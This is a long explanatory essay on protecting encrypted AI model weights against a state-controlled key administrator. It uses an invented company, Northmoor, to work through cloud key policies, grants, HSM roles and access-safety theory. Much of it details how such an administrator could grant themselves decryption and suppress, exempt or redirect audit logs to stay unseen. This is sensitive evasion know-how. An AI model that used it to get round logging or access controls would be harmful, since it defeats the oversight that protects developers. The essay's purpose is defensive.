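# Key administrators who can both release decryption keys and change audit logging

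## Background: encrypted weights, the keys that open them and the people who manage the keys

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model can do. Companies that build the most capable models try to keep the weights secret. They commonly encrypt the weights file and hold the key in a special device or a cloud service that logs each use. Key administrators decide which people and programs may use a key, and some of them can also change what the log records. A spy agency that controls one of these administrators may not need to break the encryption to get the weights.

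### Why one readable copy is enough

The US research organization RAND (2024) focused its AI security work on weights because they combine the computing power, training data and improvements in method that make a model expensive. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, meaning how the weights fit together. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

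Nobody can undo a theft of model weights. The thief has a copy, and disabling the key afterward does nothing to an already decrypted file. By RAND's count, such a theft had already happened once, and perhaps twice, to a model that was then among the best in the world. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove the safety training and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model. A log that reveals the theft a week later still helps investigators.

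### Envelope encryption, step by step

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them in cryptographic operations without revealing them. A key service is a networked service that uses keys on behalf of authorized callers. Usually a cloud provider runs it on top of HSMs. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one called Key Management Service, which consists of web-facing computers, called service hosts, with a fleet of HSMs behind them.

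Weights run to terabytes, and sending them through an HSM would be impractical. Developers can use envelope encryption instead: they encrypt the data with a data key, and the data key with a master key that stays in the HSM or key service. If W stands for the weights, D for the data key and M for the master key, the developer stores two things:

Enc(D, W) and Enc(M, D)

Encrypting the weights produces a huge encrypted file and a tiny encrypted data key. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the key service creates the data key and returns it in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a master key. The developer's program uses the readable form to encrypt the weights outside the key service, and should then erase that form from memory. The encrypted form can safely be stored beside the file. Alibaba Cloud's *Use envelope encryption* recommends the same storage arrangement.

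Opening the file again takes these steps:

1. A program, say the one that runs the model for customers, fetches the encrypted file and the encrypted data key from storage.
2. It sends the encrypted data key to the key service with a request to decrypt. The program signs the request with a credential that, as AWS requires, belongs to an identity in the customer's account.
3. The key service checks the signature, then checks whether the access rules allow this identity to decrypt with this master key.
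4. If they do, an HSM decrypts the data key. The master key is in readable form only inside the HSM's memory, and according to AWS only for a few milliseconds.
5. The readable data key travels back to the program, which decrypts the weights.
6. The key service writes an entry in the log. At AWS the log is a separate product, CloudTrail, which covers both the use and the management of keys.

The log entry therefore records the release of a data key, not the decryption of the weights, which happens on a machine that the key service cannot monitor. AWS states that its key service does not track data keys after releasing them. Anyone who obtains D can decrypt every copy of the file that was encrypted with it, as often as they like, without making another request, so the key service's log can show the theft only at step 6.

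Encryption also does not protect readable copies kept elsewhere, which a thief can use without the keys. Thiergart said in 2025 that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centers.

### Users, administrators, policies and the audit trail

A key user is a person or program allowed to encrypt or decrypt with a key. A key administrator is a person or program allowed to manage a key or its access rules, whether or not they are allowed to use the key. This definition includes administrators who are not allowed to decrypt, since they may be able to edit the rule that forbids it.

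That rule is normally in the key policy, which is attached to a key and states who may use it and who may manage it. Every key in Amazon's service has exactly one key policy. AWS gives no identity access to a key by default, not even the key's creator or the root user, the most powerful login in a customer's account. Access has to come from the key policy, from a policy elsewhere in the account, or from a grant, a separate permission attached to the key. An explicit denial overrides any of them. Policies elsewhere in the account can allow access only if the key policy permits this, as the default key policy does. Someone who reads only the key policy may therefore miss people who can use the key.

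The audit trail is the record of key uses and administrative changes, together with the settings that control what is recorded and where it is sent. The settings are included because someone can change them to keep events out of the log, even if every entry in the log is accurate.

### What the HSM enforces and what the account enforces

Cloud providers make strong promises about HSMs, and there is no particular reason to doubt them here. AWS says that no mechanism exists for anyone, including its own operators, to view or export a readable master key, even during disaster recovery. According to AWS's *Internal communication security*, commands that would alter an HSM's critical protections need signatures from several Amazon operators, so one rogue operator can't make these changes alone. This is an example of quorum authentication, a check that enough registered people have approved. The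 HSM verifies each signature and then checks that the signers satisfy the rule for that command.

Requests from customers take another path. They arrive at a service host, which communicates with the HSM over an encrypted session, and the HSM checks that the host is genuine. The HSM cannot check whether a given employee of the customer should be on the list of people who can decrypt. That list belongs to the customer's account, and AWS gives the account's owner "complete and exclusive control" over its authorization policies. If an administrator adds someone to the list, that person's next decrypt request is authorized, and the HSM will serve it correctly.

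| Rule | What enforces it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The master key never leaves in readable form | The HSM | Nobody, according to AWS |
| The HSM's own critical protections | The HSM, by checking signatures | Several Amazon operators together |
| Who may decrypt with the master key | Policies in the customer's account | Those whom the customer allows to manage access |
| Which key events reach the customer's log store | Settings in the customer's account | Those whom the customer allows to manage logging |

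The controls in the first two rows protect the customer against Amazon and against anyone who steals an HSM. A customer's own administrator works in the last two rows, and the quorum in the second row does not constrain that person. The terms "FIPS-validated HSM" (FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for such devices) and "quorum-based access controls" in a provider's description do not mean that the customer's staff are under the same controls, unless the customer arranges it.

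AWS also lets customers back their keys with HSMs that they control, either in Amazon's data centers or in their own. The customer's people then take over some of the work that Amazon's operators would otherwise do. Rules built into the HSM can then restrict what these people do, but they also gain new powers over the HSM.

### An adversary with one administrator

The adversary here is a state intelligence service that controls one key administrator. RAND's catalogue of 38 methods for stealing weights includes the main ways to gain that control: compromising existing credentials, bribery, extortion, and placing a candidate in a job. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, who included security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats, disagreed widely about how feasible many of the nondigital methods were. They generally agreed that the risk from insiders was significant and deserved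 serious effort.

The companies now treat the danger as real. In a filing before its November 2026 stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of this, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). It also warned that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join. Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community to watch its own employees.

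Sources disagree about how well such measures work. In early December 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) relayed a finding, reported by the Financial Times, that OpenAI and Anthropic lack sufficient protection against state-backed attackers. According to Faisal's summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), unnamed sources placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, which is roughly enough against criminal gangs. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating, but Faisal also reports that Anthropic's August risk report put sophisticated insiders out of scope for its current safeguards. None of this coverage describes how either company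 manages its keys.

A request signed with an administrator's stolen credential is as valid to the key service as one from an administrator whom the adversary has recruited or threatened. A thief can reach only what the stolen credential opens, and the credential's owner may notice something odd. A recruited administrator knows the company's habits and can give a colleague a plausible excuse for a strange change. An administrator acting under threat can do the same, but might welcome a quiet way to raise the alarm.

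### Four conditions for decrypting unseen

A decryption is unseen if no one else reads a record of it, or of the change that hid it, in time to act. The adversary has to meet four conditions to decrypt the weights unseen.

Obtaining the encrypted file depends on storage permissions and network traffic, and a key administrator may have no special access to either. RAND argued that the large size of weights makes copying them easier to monitor or prevent. However, a different person or an ordinary network intruder can take the file long before anyone uses the key. Developers often store the encrypted data key next to the file, so the thief is likely to get both at once.

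The adversary needs the key service to decrypt the data key only once. The administrator may already have permission to decrypt, or may be able to grant it or act through a program that has it. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, so size is not an obstacle at this step.

The administrator might keep the decryption out of the record by stopping the log, narrowing what it covers or sending it somewhere else. The definition also treats a decryption as unrecorded if nobody reads its log entry until the weights are gone. The administrator could therefore leave the logging unchanged and make the decrypt request under the name of the program that makes such requests all day, so that nobody notices it in time.

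Editing a key policy or a logging setting is an administrative event that normally creates its own log entry. The adversary must also suppress that entry, or finish before someone acts on it.

How long a security team has to stop a theft depends on when the adversary takes the encrypted file. Moving 2 terabytes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes nearly four and a half hours, so a team that notices a suspicious change in the first hour can still cut the connection. If the adversary took the file months earlier, the theft is complete as soon as they receive the data key. The team then has only the time between the administrator's change and the decrypt request that follows it, which may be seconds.

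A defense needs to prevent only one of the four conditions, but it must do so on every route the administrator could take. The most familiar measure is to remove the administrator's permission to decrypt, which prevents the second condition on one route. The administrator may still be able to restore that permission.

### An invented developer

Northmoor, an invented AI company, protects its model weights in an ordinary way. It keeps one 2-terabyte weights file in cloud storage. A data key encrypts the file, and a single master key in a cloud key service encrypts the data key. One program, the inference service that runs the model for customers, has permission to decrypt with the master key.

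Five employees, A to E, are the key administrators. None has permission to decrypt, but each, acting alone, can edit the key policy and change the settings that control which events go to Northmoor's log store. A separate security team monitors that store. None of the administrators belong to the team, and its members have no power over the keys.

A state service controls A. The other four, the security team and the cloud provider are all honest. On the first morning, a decrypt request from A would fail, and the log store would record the attempt. Under the current permissions in Northmoor's chart, no person at the company can open the weights, but A's job is to change those permissions.

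## The power to decide who may use a key

Permission to use a key covers cryptographic operations, mainly encryption and decryption. Someone who wants the weights needs decryption, but a count of the people who can decrypt should also include anyone who can re-encrypt. AWS, for example, has a permission that lets its holder re-encrypt a data key under a different master key. If the holder can decrypt with that second master key, they can then read the data key.

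Permission to manage a key covers changes to the key itself, such as rotating, disabling or deleting it, and changes to who may use it. Only the power to change who may use the key leads to decryption, and it does so whenever a person can, acting alone, set the access rules to let an identity they control decrypt. That identity can be their own login, an account they just created, or a colleague's account whose password they can reset.

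### The default AWS key policy

AWS attaches a default policy to a key if the customer who creates it doesn't write one. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, the policy for a key created by a program has a single statement, which concerns the whole account. If someone creates the key in the web console, the policy also has statements for the administrators and users that person picks.

The account statement gives the customer's account every operation on the key. The account can then grant permissions on the key through its own access rules, called identity and access management (IAM) policies. The statement does not by itself let any ordinary user or role decrypt. (A role at AWS is an identity that people or programs take on temporarily.) An IAM policy belongs to a user or role and can cover many keys. Anyone who can write and attach IAM policies can therefore give a person decryption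 rights without editing the key policy or appearing in it.

Such a change normally leaves a log entry that describes a user or a role. If the role received a broad administrator policy, the entry may not mention the key, and a colleague who watches only for changes to the key would miss it. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* advises customers to keep strong controls on who can edit or attach either kind of policy. AWS's *Best practices for IAM policies* recommends granting access in key policies where possible, because each key policy affects only one key.

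AWS includes the account statement so that somebody can always manage the key. If a key policy names only one user and someone deletes that user, nobody can manage the key, and the customer has to ask AWS Support to restore access. The account statement prevents this because the root user exists until the customer closes the account.

The administrators statement names the people or roles who manage the key and lists what they may do. The list does not include decryption or any other cryptographic operation.

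| Permission in the default administrators statement | What it allows | Does it lead to decryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Put* | Replacing the key policy | Yes |
| Create* | Creating grants and aliases (alternative names for a key) | Yes, through grants |
| Tagging and untagging | Changing the labels on the key | Only if an IAM policy depends on the labels |
| Update* | Changing an alias or the key's description | Only if a key policy or IAM policy depends on the alias |
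| Enable*, Disable* | Turning the key, or its automatic rotation, on and off | No |
| Revoke* | Deleting grants | No |
| Describe*, Get*, List* | Viewing the key's settings, policy and grants | No |
| Delete* | Deleting aliases, and key material that the customer imported | No |
| Scheduling and canceling deletion | Destroying the key, or stopping its destruction | No |
| Rotating on demand | Giving the key new material | No |

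AWS warns that administrators covered by this statement can rewrite the policy and issue grants, so they can give themselves and others permissions that the statement does not list. An administrator without decrypt permission can therefore add it. Withholding it still prevents accidental use and forces a dishonest administrator to make a change first, which normally creates a log entry before the decryption does.

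Each asterisk in the table is a wildcard that stands for every operation whose name begins with that verb, and ten of the entries in the statement have one. When AWS adds an operation with a matching name, existing administrators can use it immediately, even though the customer has changed nothing. A company that approves a key policy may therefore be approving powers that AWS has not yet introduced. Customers can replace the wildcards with a fixed list of operations, which is tedious to maintain but easier to reason about.

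The default policy also lets key users encrypt, decrypt and re-encrypt data, and create data keys. The list of key users can include entire AWS accounts that belong to someone else. Key users can also create grants, but only for AWS services, such as a storage service that needs the key to protect the user's files. A customer can therefore let people share access to a key without letting them share it with anyone they like.

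### Grants, tags and replicas

A grant lets one identity, which can be in another account or organization, perform certain operations with one key. AWS says that permission to create grants has security implications "much like" those of permission to set the key policy. Someone who gets this permission from a policy can let others decrypt even if they aren't allowed to decrypt themselves. If the permission comes from a grant, they can pass on only the permissions in that grant.

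Grants are meant to be temporary. Amazon's services create one for a task and remove it afterward, without changing the key policy. This makes periodic reviews of the policy a weaker control. A reviewer can list the grants that currently exist, but if an administrator created a grant on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday, a reviewer on Wednesday would find it only in CloudTrail, which records the creation of grants.

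Defenders cannot rely on a delay before a new grant takes effect either. A grant usually takes less than a few seconds to spread through the key service, and occasionally several minutes, but AWS provides a token that lets the recipient use it immediately. It is better to limit in advance what an administrator may grant, and AWS's *Controlling access to grants* (2025) describes conditions that a customer can place on the permission to create grants.

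Tags are labels that customers attach to keys, often for accounting, but they can also determine access. AWS gives the example of an IAM policy that lets its holders decrypt with any key tagged as a test key. If Northmoor had such a policy for its testers, an administrator who put that tag on the master key for the weights would give every tester permission to decrypt with it. The change could take up to five minutes to take effect. Aliases can also determine access in this way. AWS warns that administrators who can neither edit policies nor create grants may still control access to a key through its tags and aliases.

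Changing a key's tags or aliases can affect who may use the key only where a policy depends on them. Rules based on a key's tags work only in IAM policies, so they can allow access only if the key policy lets IAM policies do so. A key policy can itself make access depend on the alias used in a request. The customer can prevent such changes by denying most people permission to alter the sensitive tags and aliases. Removing a tag can also open access, because some companies use tags to deny it.

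A less obvious route is to replicate a key that the customer has set up for use in several regions of Amazon's cloud. The default policy for such a key lets administrators create a replica in another region. The replica has the same key material, but AWS key policies are regional, so the original's policy does not apply to it. A company that restricts the original must therefore also decide who may create replicas and who sets their policies.

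### Google's key managers and project owners

Google Cloud distinguishes key managers, who create, rotate and destroy keys, from key users, who encrypt and decrypt with them. Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* says the aim is to prevent any single identity from having every permission needed for a malicious action. When a Google service encrypts stored data with a customer's key, Google recommends giving only a service account (an identity for a program) permission to use the key.

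The standard role for a key manager, Cloud KMS Admin, does not include permission to decrypt directly. But Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service roles and permissions* shows that it includes permission to set a key's access policy, so a key manager can add key users, including themselves. The role also includes permission to decrypt "via delegation", through other Google Cloud services. An administrator who also had access to the stored file might be able to read it that way without changing any rule on the key.

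Google organizes a customer's resources in a hierarchy, with keys in key rings, key rings in projects, projects in folders, and folders in an organization. A role granted at one level applies to everything below it. The owner of a project therefore also owns every key in it, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*. The Owner role includes permission both to manage keys and to decrypt with them, so a project owner starts with the decryption permission that a Cloud KMS Admin would have to acquire.

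*Access control with IAM* also says that only holders of the Owner and Cloud KMS Admin roles can grant or revoke access to keys. This seems too narrow, because Google's catalog of roles lists Security Admin, a general role whose name does not mention keys, among those that can set access policies on key service resources. The catalog also lists Data Scientist and Dev Ops with the dedicated decrypter roles among those that can decrypt. An AI company could easily give a researcher one of these two roles for an entire project without considering the master key. Northmoor's chart of key administrators would not include that researcher.

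Google's Security Command Center reports any identity, including a project owner, that has both administrative and cryptographic permissions on the same key. It checks only current permissions, so it would miss a Cloud KMS Admin who does not have the decrypter role but could add it. Google also suggests deny policies, which can prevent key managers from decrypting data even if they acquire other roles. These policies help if the key manager cannot edit them, which depends on rules set above the key manager's level.

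### HSM officers who cannot use keys

Some services put the access rules inside the HSM. In Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM, the general access rules of the customer's cloud subscription determine who can create and delete HSMs, while the HSM enforces a separate set of roles that control access to the keys. A subscription administrator can delete the HSM but, Microsoft says, cannot access the keys or assign themselves a role inside it. This is an improvement on Azure's ordinary key vaults, where, according to Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets*, a person with the general Contributor role can gain access to the keys by setting an access policy.

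The roles inside the HSM still include people who can give themselves access. Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM* describes them as follows:

- The Administrator manages roles, backups and the HSM's security domain (the material for recovering it), but cannot perform key management operations.
- The Crypto Officer manages roles and can purge, recover or export keys, but has no other power over keys.
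- The Policy Administrator creates and deletes role assignments.
- The Crypto User works with the keys and can decrypt.

None of the first three roles permits decryption, but all three let their holder assign the Crypto User role, which does. The Crypto Officer's permission to export keys would be a more direct way to gain decryption for any key that can leave the HSM.

Microsoft also notes that someone with the Global Administrator role, the most powerful in its identity service Entra, can assign the HSM's Administrator role without having any role in the HSM. Microsoft says this is deliberate, because customers need a way to set up and recover the HSM. The separation between the subscription and the HSM therefore does not prevent the people who run the company's logins from assigning that role. Microsoft recommends Privileged Identity Management, which grants such roles only for a limited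 time, shows who has them and can require approval.

With AWS CloudHSM, the customer manages the HSMs more or less directly. According to AWS, HSM users are separate from the users in the customer's AWS account, and the HSM itself checks their credentials. Control of the account is therefore not enough to use a key. An HSM admin, called a crypto officer in AWS's older tools, manages users but not keys. A crypto user creates, manages and uses keys.

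The officer can create crypto users, but a new crypto user can't use existing keys unless the users who created them share them. More directly, the officer can change an existing crypto user's password, log in as that user and decrypt. AWS's *Change a user's password with CloudHSM CLI* says that an admin can change another user's password without knowing the current one. The same operation can also remove the user's registered key for two-factor login.

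This route is easy to notice, at least when the crypto user is a program that runs all day. The HSM refuses to change the password of a user who is logged in, so the officer has to wait for the program to log out or force it to. Once the password is changed, the program's stored password stops working. Unless the officer also knows the old password, they can't restore it, and Northmoor's inference service would fail the next time it tried to log in. AWS says the cluster's logs also show user sessions, which gives investigators another trace. If the crypto user seldom logs in, no failed login would soon reveal the change. Customers can also configure the HSM to require approval from several officers to create users, delete them or change their passwords, but AWS requires the approval file only if the quorum value is above one.

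### Creating a new role

The power to create a role or user should be listed separately from an administrator's other powers. Companies often check role separation by confirming that no existing role combines management with decryption, but someone who can define a new role can combine them. Azure Managed HSM lets those who manage roles define custom ones, so the descriptions of the built-in roles do not limit what its Administrator or Crypto Officer can arrange.

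A new identity's initial permissions differ between services. At AWS it starts with none, and its creator gains nothing from it until someone adds it to a policy or a grant. A customer can have different people create identities and give them access. In CloudHSM, the officer chooses a new user's type, and a crypto user can work with keys from the start, but only those it owns or that others have shared with it.

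If Northmoor denied decryption to A, B, C, D and E by name, the rule would not apply to a sixth account that A created. Google's suggested rule denies decryption to everyone other than service accounts, so it would cover any new human user but not a new service account. Northmoor must therefore also restrict who can create service accounts and who can act through them.

Access systems can limit which roles a person may assign. Azure's ordinary key vaults have a Data Access Administrator role whose holder can assign only the roles on a fixed list that Microsoft publishes. This keeps the holder from taking over the rest of the subscription. But the list includes Key Vault Crypto User, so the holder can still let someone use the keys.

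Whoever creates a key at AWS sets its first policy. Creating a new key does not give that person access to weights already encrypted under another key, since the new key cannot decrypt the old data key. The power to create keys matters for the next model if the person who creates its master key includes themselves among the users.

### The safety question

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models an access system as a table with a row for each subject (a person or program) and a column for each object (here, a key). The cell P[s, o] contains the rights that subject s has over object o. Each command that changes the table first checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects.

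A system is "safe" for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell of the table where it did not exist before. An auditor can read the table to learn what people can do now, but safety depends on every table that the commands could produce from it.

Northmoor makes a small example. Let M be the master key, A the compromised administrator and I the inference service. On the first morning:

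P[A, M] = {manage}  
P[I, M] = {decrypt}

The company's rules amount to one command: if x has "manage" over M, x may add "decrypt" to the cell of any subject y. Nothing requires x and y to be different people. With A in both places, the next table reads:

P[A, M] = {manage, decrypt}

The system is unsafe in one step. In the 1976 model's first example, a file's owner can likewise give any right except ownership to any subject, "including the owner himself".

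Harrison and colleagues recommended removing reliable subjects from the table before asking whether a system is safe. Otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe", because an owner can always give a right away. That advice suits someone who trusts the owner and worries about where the right might go next. Here the adversary controls the trusted person, A, so the test has to keep A and remove B, C, D and E to show what A can do without their help.

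Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, pointed out that when we ask whether a subject can gain a right it did not have before, "before" could mean just before the last command or at the start. They distinguished six versions of the question. The version that fits a key administrator is whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right over a particular object that it did not have at the start. To find out whether the administrator could decrypt data unseen, one has to ask this about every identity the administrator controls or could create.

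The main result of the 1976 paper is that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. The proof uses an access system that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's memory tape, and rights represent the symbols written in them. Whenever the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A certain right appears in a new place exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will. Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors elsewhere in the paper and showed that the safety question is also undecidable when asked about a particular subject and object.

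The proof depends on the ability to create subjects. Without commands that create anything, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can in principle examine every state, although Harrison and colleagues showed that the general problem remains very hard, probably requiring exponential time. An administrator's power to create roles is a practical example of subject creation. A reviewer who has traced what every existing identity could come to do must repeat the work for each identity that might be created.

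It is still easy to see that A can decrypt, which takes one command. As Harrison and colleagues said, the theorem also does not rule out proving that a particular company's setup is safe. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a more restricted system, also from 1976, for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025) notes how much the difficulty depends on the exact formulation. It therefore helps developers to keep the rules around the master key few and simple, so that somebody can check all the routes.

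Automated tools help with part of this. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) describes Zelkova, an internal AWS service that uses automated reasoning to check whether IAM policies allow unintended access. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) observes that existing checkers need a complete policy and test one version at a time. They can confirm that today's policy denies A decryption, but to answer the safety question they would have to check the policies that A could write.

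The 1976 commands can check that a right is present but not that one is absent. In AWS, a denial overrides any permission, so the search for routes must also include an administrator who gains access by deleting a denial.

### Hard cases

A at Northmoor can change the rules on who may use a key without anyone else's help, and so can obtain permission to decrypt. Whether other key administrators can do the same depends on what else they have access to.

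Google recommends dedicated key projects for organizations with strict regulatory requirements. A central security team manages the keys there and has no access to the projects that hold the data. A member of that team could obtain permission to use the master key but would have nothing to decrypt, because the encrypted data key is normally stored with the weights file. They could, however, give the permission to someone else. An intruder who had already copied the file and the encrypted data key could then decrypt the weights. A state intelligence service would therefore need to steal this data as well as gain use of the master key, but it would not necessarily need to recruit a second employee.

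An administrator who can only rotate or delete keys cannot decrypt. AWS has separate permissions for rotating a key on demand and scheduling its deletion, so a customer can create a role with only these two. Rotation gives the key new material for future encryption and does not reveal the old material. Deletion makes the encrypted data key useless to everyone. Northmoor could lose its only copy of the weights, which would be a disaster for the company but would not give the adversary the model. This assumes that the role has a fixed list of operations, with no wildcard and no power over the account's other rules.

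The hardest case is someone who controls the AWS account but is not named in the key policy. Under the default policy, this person can decrypt because the account statement lets them grant themselves access through an IAM policy. If the customer removes that statement, even the root user can no longer gain access this way.

The key policy must still name somebody, and the person who controls the account may control that identity. Suppose the policy names the role that the inference service uses. An account administrator who can change who may use the role can give themselves access to it, and the log entry for the decryption will show a role that decrypts every day. The change to the role should also be logged, but somebody has to recognize that it affects the weights. Removing the account statement therefore protects the key only if the account's administrators cannot alter the identities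 that the policy names. It also makes the customer more dependent on AWS Support to regain control of the key after credentials are lost, and an adversary who could impersonate the customer convincingly might try to use the same recovery procedure.

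## The power to change what is recorded

An administrator who gives themselves permission to decrypt normally leaves two log entries, one for the change to the access rules and one for the decryption. To decrypt the weights undetected, they must keep both entries from anyone who would act on them. This is often possible because the people who manage the keys may also decide what the log contains, where it goes and how long the company keeps it.

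| Change to the record | What happens to the entry for a decryption | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the log | The system never writes it | Older entries, a sudden silence and usually an entry for the change |
| Leaving out a class of events | The system never writes it | Entries for other events, usually including the change |
| Exempting a person | It is missing for that person only | Everyone else's entries, and usually one for the exemption |
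| Redirecting the log | It exists, but somewhere the usual readers may not look | The entry itself, and a gap in the old location |
| Shortening retention | It exists until the new period runs out | Any copies, and whatever somebody read before then |

Stopping the log, leaving out events or exempting people from logging affects only future entries, but nobody can later recover entries that the system never wrote. Shortening the retention period can also delete existing entries, including the one that shows how the administrator gained access. Sometimes an administrator doesn't need to change anything because the company never recorded decryptions.

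### Decryptions that go unrecorded by default

Google Cloud sorts audit records by the kind of permission a request needs. Changes to settings go into Admin Activity logs, which customers cannot turn off. Requests that read settings, or that read or write a customer's data, go into Data Access logs. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, Data Access logs are off by default except for some services in BigQuery, Google Cloud's data analysis product.

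Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies each request that the key service accepts. Decryption counts as reading data, which Google does not log by default. Setting a key's access policy counts as an administrative change, which Google always logs. Looking up the policy to see who can use the key is a Data Access event, which Google also does not log by default.

If Northmoor used Google's key service with these defaults, A would have no reason to change the logging. The log would record that A had given some identity permission to decrypt, but not whether that identity ever used the permission, so an investigator would have to assume that it had. Google Cloud recommends enabling Data Access logs where possible, but says this is to help its support staff troubleshoot.

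Microsoft Azure's *Audit Key Vault Data Access* explains that Azure similarly keeps no record of interactions with the data in a key vault until a customer creates a diagnostic setting, which determines which logs Azure keeps and where it sends them. A security benchmark reproduced by Cloudaware, a software vendor, also lists this logging as off by default for key vaults. Azure automatically records management operations on the vault in a separate Activity Log.

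According to Microsoft, Azure Managed HSM also needs a diagnostic setting and has only one log category, AuditEvent. A customer therefore can't keep the entries for role changes inside the HSM while dropping those for decryptions, but removing the setting would presumably hide both a new role and its use.

The setting belongs to Azure's general monitoring service, so permission to change it comes from the cloud subscription, not from the roles inside the HSM. Someone who manages only those roles could arrange to decrypt but could not switch off the log. The danger is a person who is also a subscription administrator, a role that allows switching off the log but gives no access to the keys by itself. Removing the setting is a management operation, so the Activity Log should still record it.

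### Leaving out the key service

In AWS, a setting called a trail delivers CloudTrail's entries to the customer's log store. These include decryptions by default, but customers can exclude the key service's events from a trail.

Cost is an ordinary reason to exclude the key service's events from the audit log. Operations such as encrypting, decrypting and generating data keys account for more than 99% of those events, according to AWS's *Logging management events* (2025), and logging them can add substantially to the bill of a customer with more than one trail. An administrator could give this reason for the change, and the colleague who reviews it might well agree.

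The exclusion covers all of the key service's events, including key policy changes and new grants as well as decryptions, so a single change to the logging keeps both of the entries that would have exposed A out of the trail. AWS warns that this "can obscure actions that use your KMS keys" and advises caution in granting permission to do it. If a customer later removes the exclusion, the trail starts recording these events again but cannot recover the ones it missed.

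CloudTrail still logs the exclusion, because changing a trail is an operation on CloudTrail, not on the key service. AWS tells customers whose key events are missing to look for that entry. This works if somebody notices the events are missing, which is fairly likely at Northmoor. The inference service makes decrypt requests all day, so their sudden absence from the log should look wrong even to someone who knows little about keys.

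Limiting a trail to write events is less drastic than excluding the key service, and a reviewer who checks only for that exclusion would miss the change. AWS classes decryption as a read event and disabling or deleting a key as a write event, so the trail would keep the administrative changes but drop every decryption. AWS suggests this setting as a way to reduce volume while keeping the relevant events. That is sensible for a company whose main fear is losing its keys, but an AI developer also needs to know who used them.

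At AWS, CloudTrail also keeps an event history, separate from trails, of the last 90 days of management events in each region, including those of the key service. Nobody in the account can edit this history or turn it off. A decryption excluded from a trail would not reach Northmoor's log store or set off any alarm that depends on the store, but an investigator who knew to look in the event history within 90 days could still find it.

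Using more than one AWS account can preserve evidence too. If someone in one account uses a key that belongs to another, AWS logs the operation in both. Northmoor could keep its master key in one account and run the inference service in another. An administrator who narrowed the trail in one account would then leave the other account's trail intact. But when the key service denies access to a caller from another account, only the caller's account logs the attempt, so the key's owners would not learn from their own log that an outsider had been testing the key's access rules.

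### Exempting one person

Google lets customers exempt identities, including groups, from Data Access logging. An exempt identity's requests don't appear in those logs, while everyone else's still do. Google gives the example of a company that doesn't want to record what its internal testing accounts do.

Exempting one identity from logging is harder to notice than excluding the whole key service. If A were the only exempt identity at Northmoor, the log would still fill with the inference service's decryptions, and the security team would see nothing unusual about the volume.

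Google Cloud stores the exemptions in the IAM policy of the project, folder or organization, which also lists who has which role there. Anyone with permission to set a project's policy can therefore give an identity the right to decrypt and exempt that identity from the log, making both changes together.

Google records the new policy in the Admin Activity log, and the administrator cannot prevent this. However, giving a new employee access to the project also changes its policy, so in a company where such changes are common, somebody has to read each entry to find the one that contains an exemption.

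Some key administrators in Google Cloud cannot change what the log records. Setting a project's policy requires a different permission from setting the policy of a key in it, so a Cloud KMS Admin would need another role to stop the log from recording a decryption. A project owner can set both policies, which is another reason to count project owners as key administrators even if they never work with keys.

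A project cannot turn off a Data Access log that its parent folder or organization has enabled. According to Google Cloud, though, a project can add identities to the exemption list, so a company that enforces logging at the folder or organization level should check each project's exemptions. It should also review old exemptions, because it might have exempted a busy service account years ago to save money. An administrator who can act through that account can decrypt data without creating a Data Access log entry or changing any logging setting.

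AWS has a comparable filter for its event data stores, which are searchable collections of CloudTrail events. Customers can exclude events by operation name or by the identity of whoever performed the operation.

Attackers have already turned off logging for selected email users. *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, by the security company Mandiant, describes the methods of APT29, a group that Mandiant and the US government link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Some licenses for Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online office software, include a log of every time anyone opens an item in a mailbox. The group used accounts that could edit licenses to remove this feature from the mailboxes it was interested in. The logging stopped immediately for those users and continued for their colleagues.

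APT29 applied the change to the mailboxes it wanted to read, whereas Google's exemption applies to the person who makes the request. In both cases the rest of the log looks normal. Computer Weekly's *Cozy Bear targets MS 365 environments with new tactics* quotes the Mandiant researcher Douglas Bienstock as saying that once the feature was off, the victim had no log to confirm which mailboxes the group had collected email from, or when. Mandiant believed that email collection was the most likely next step, but this was an inference from the group's habits and choice of targets.

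### Moving the log or letting it expire

A redirected log is still complete, but the people monitoring activity may not see all of it. AWS customers can run several trails that deliver to different places, and AWS gives the example of sending read events to one storage location and write events to another. If Northmoor did this and its security team watched only the second location, the team would see each change to a key policy but no decryptions, even though the company would have an accurate record of every decryption.

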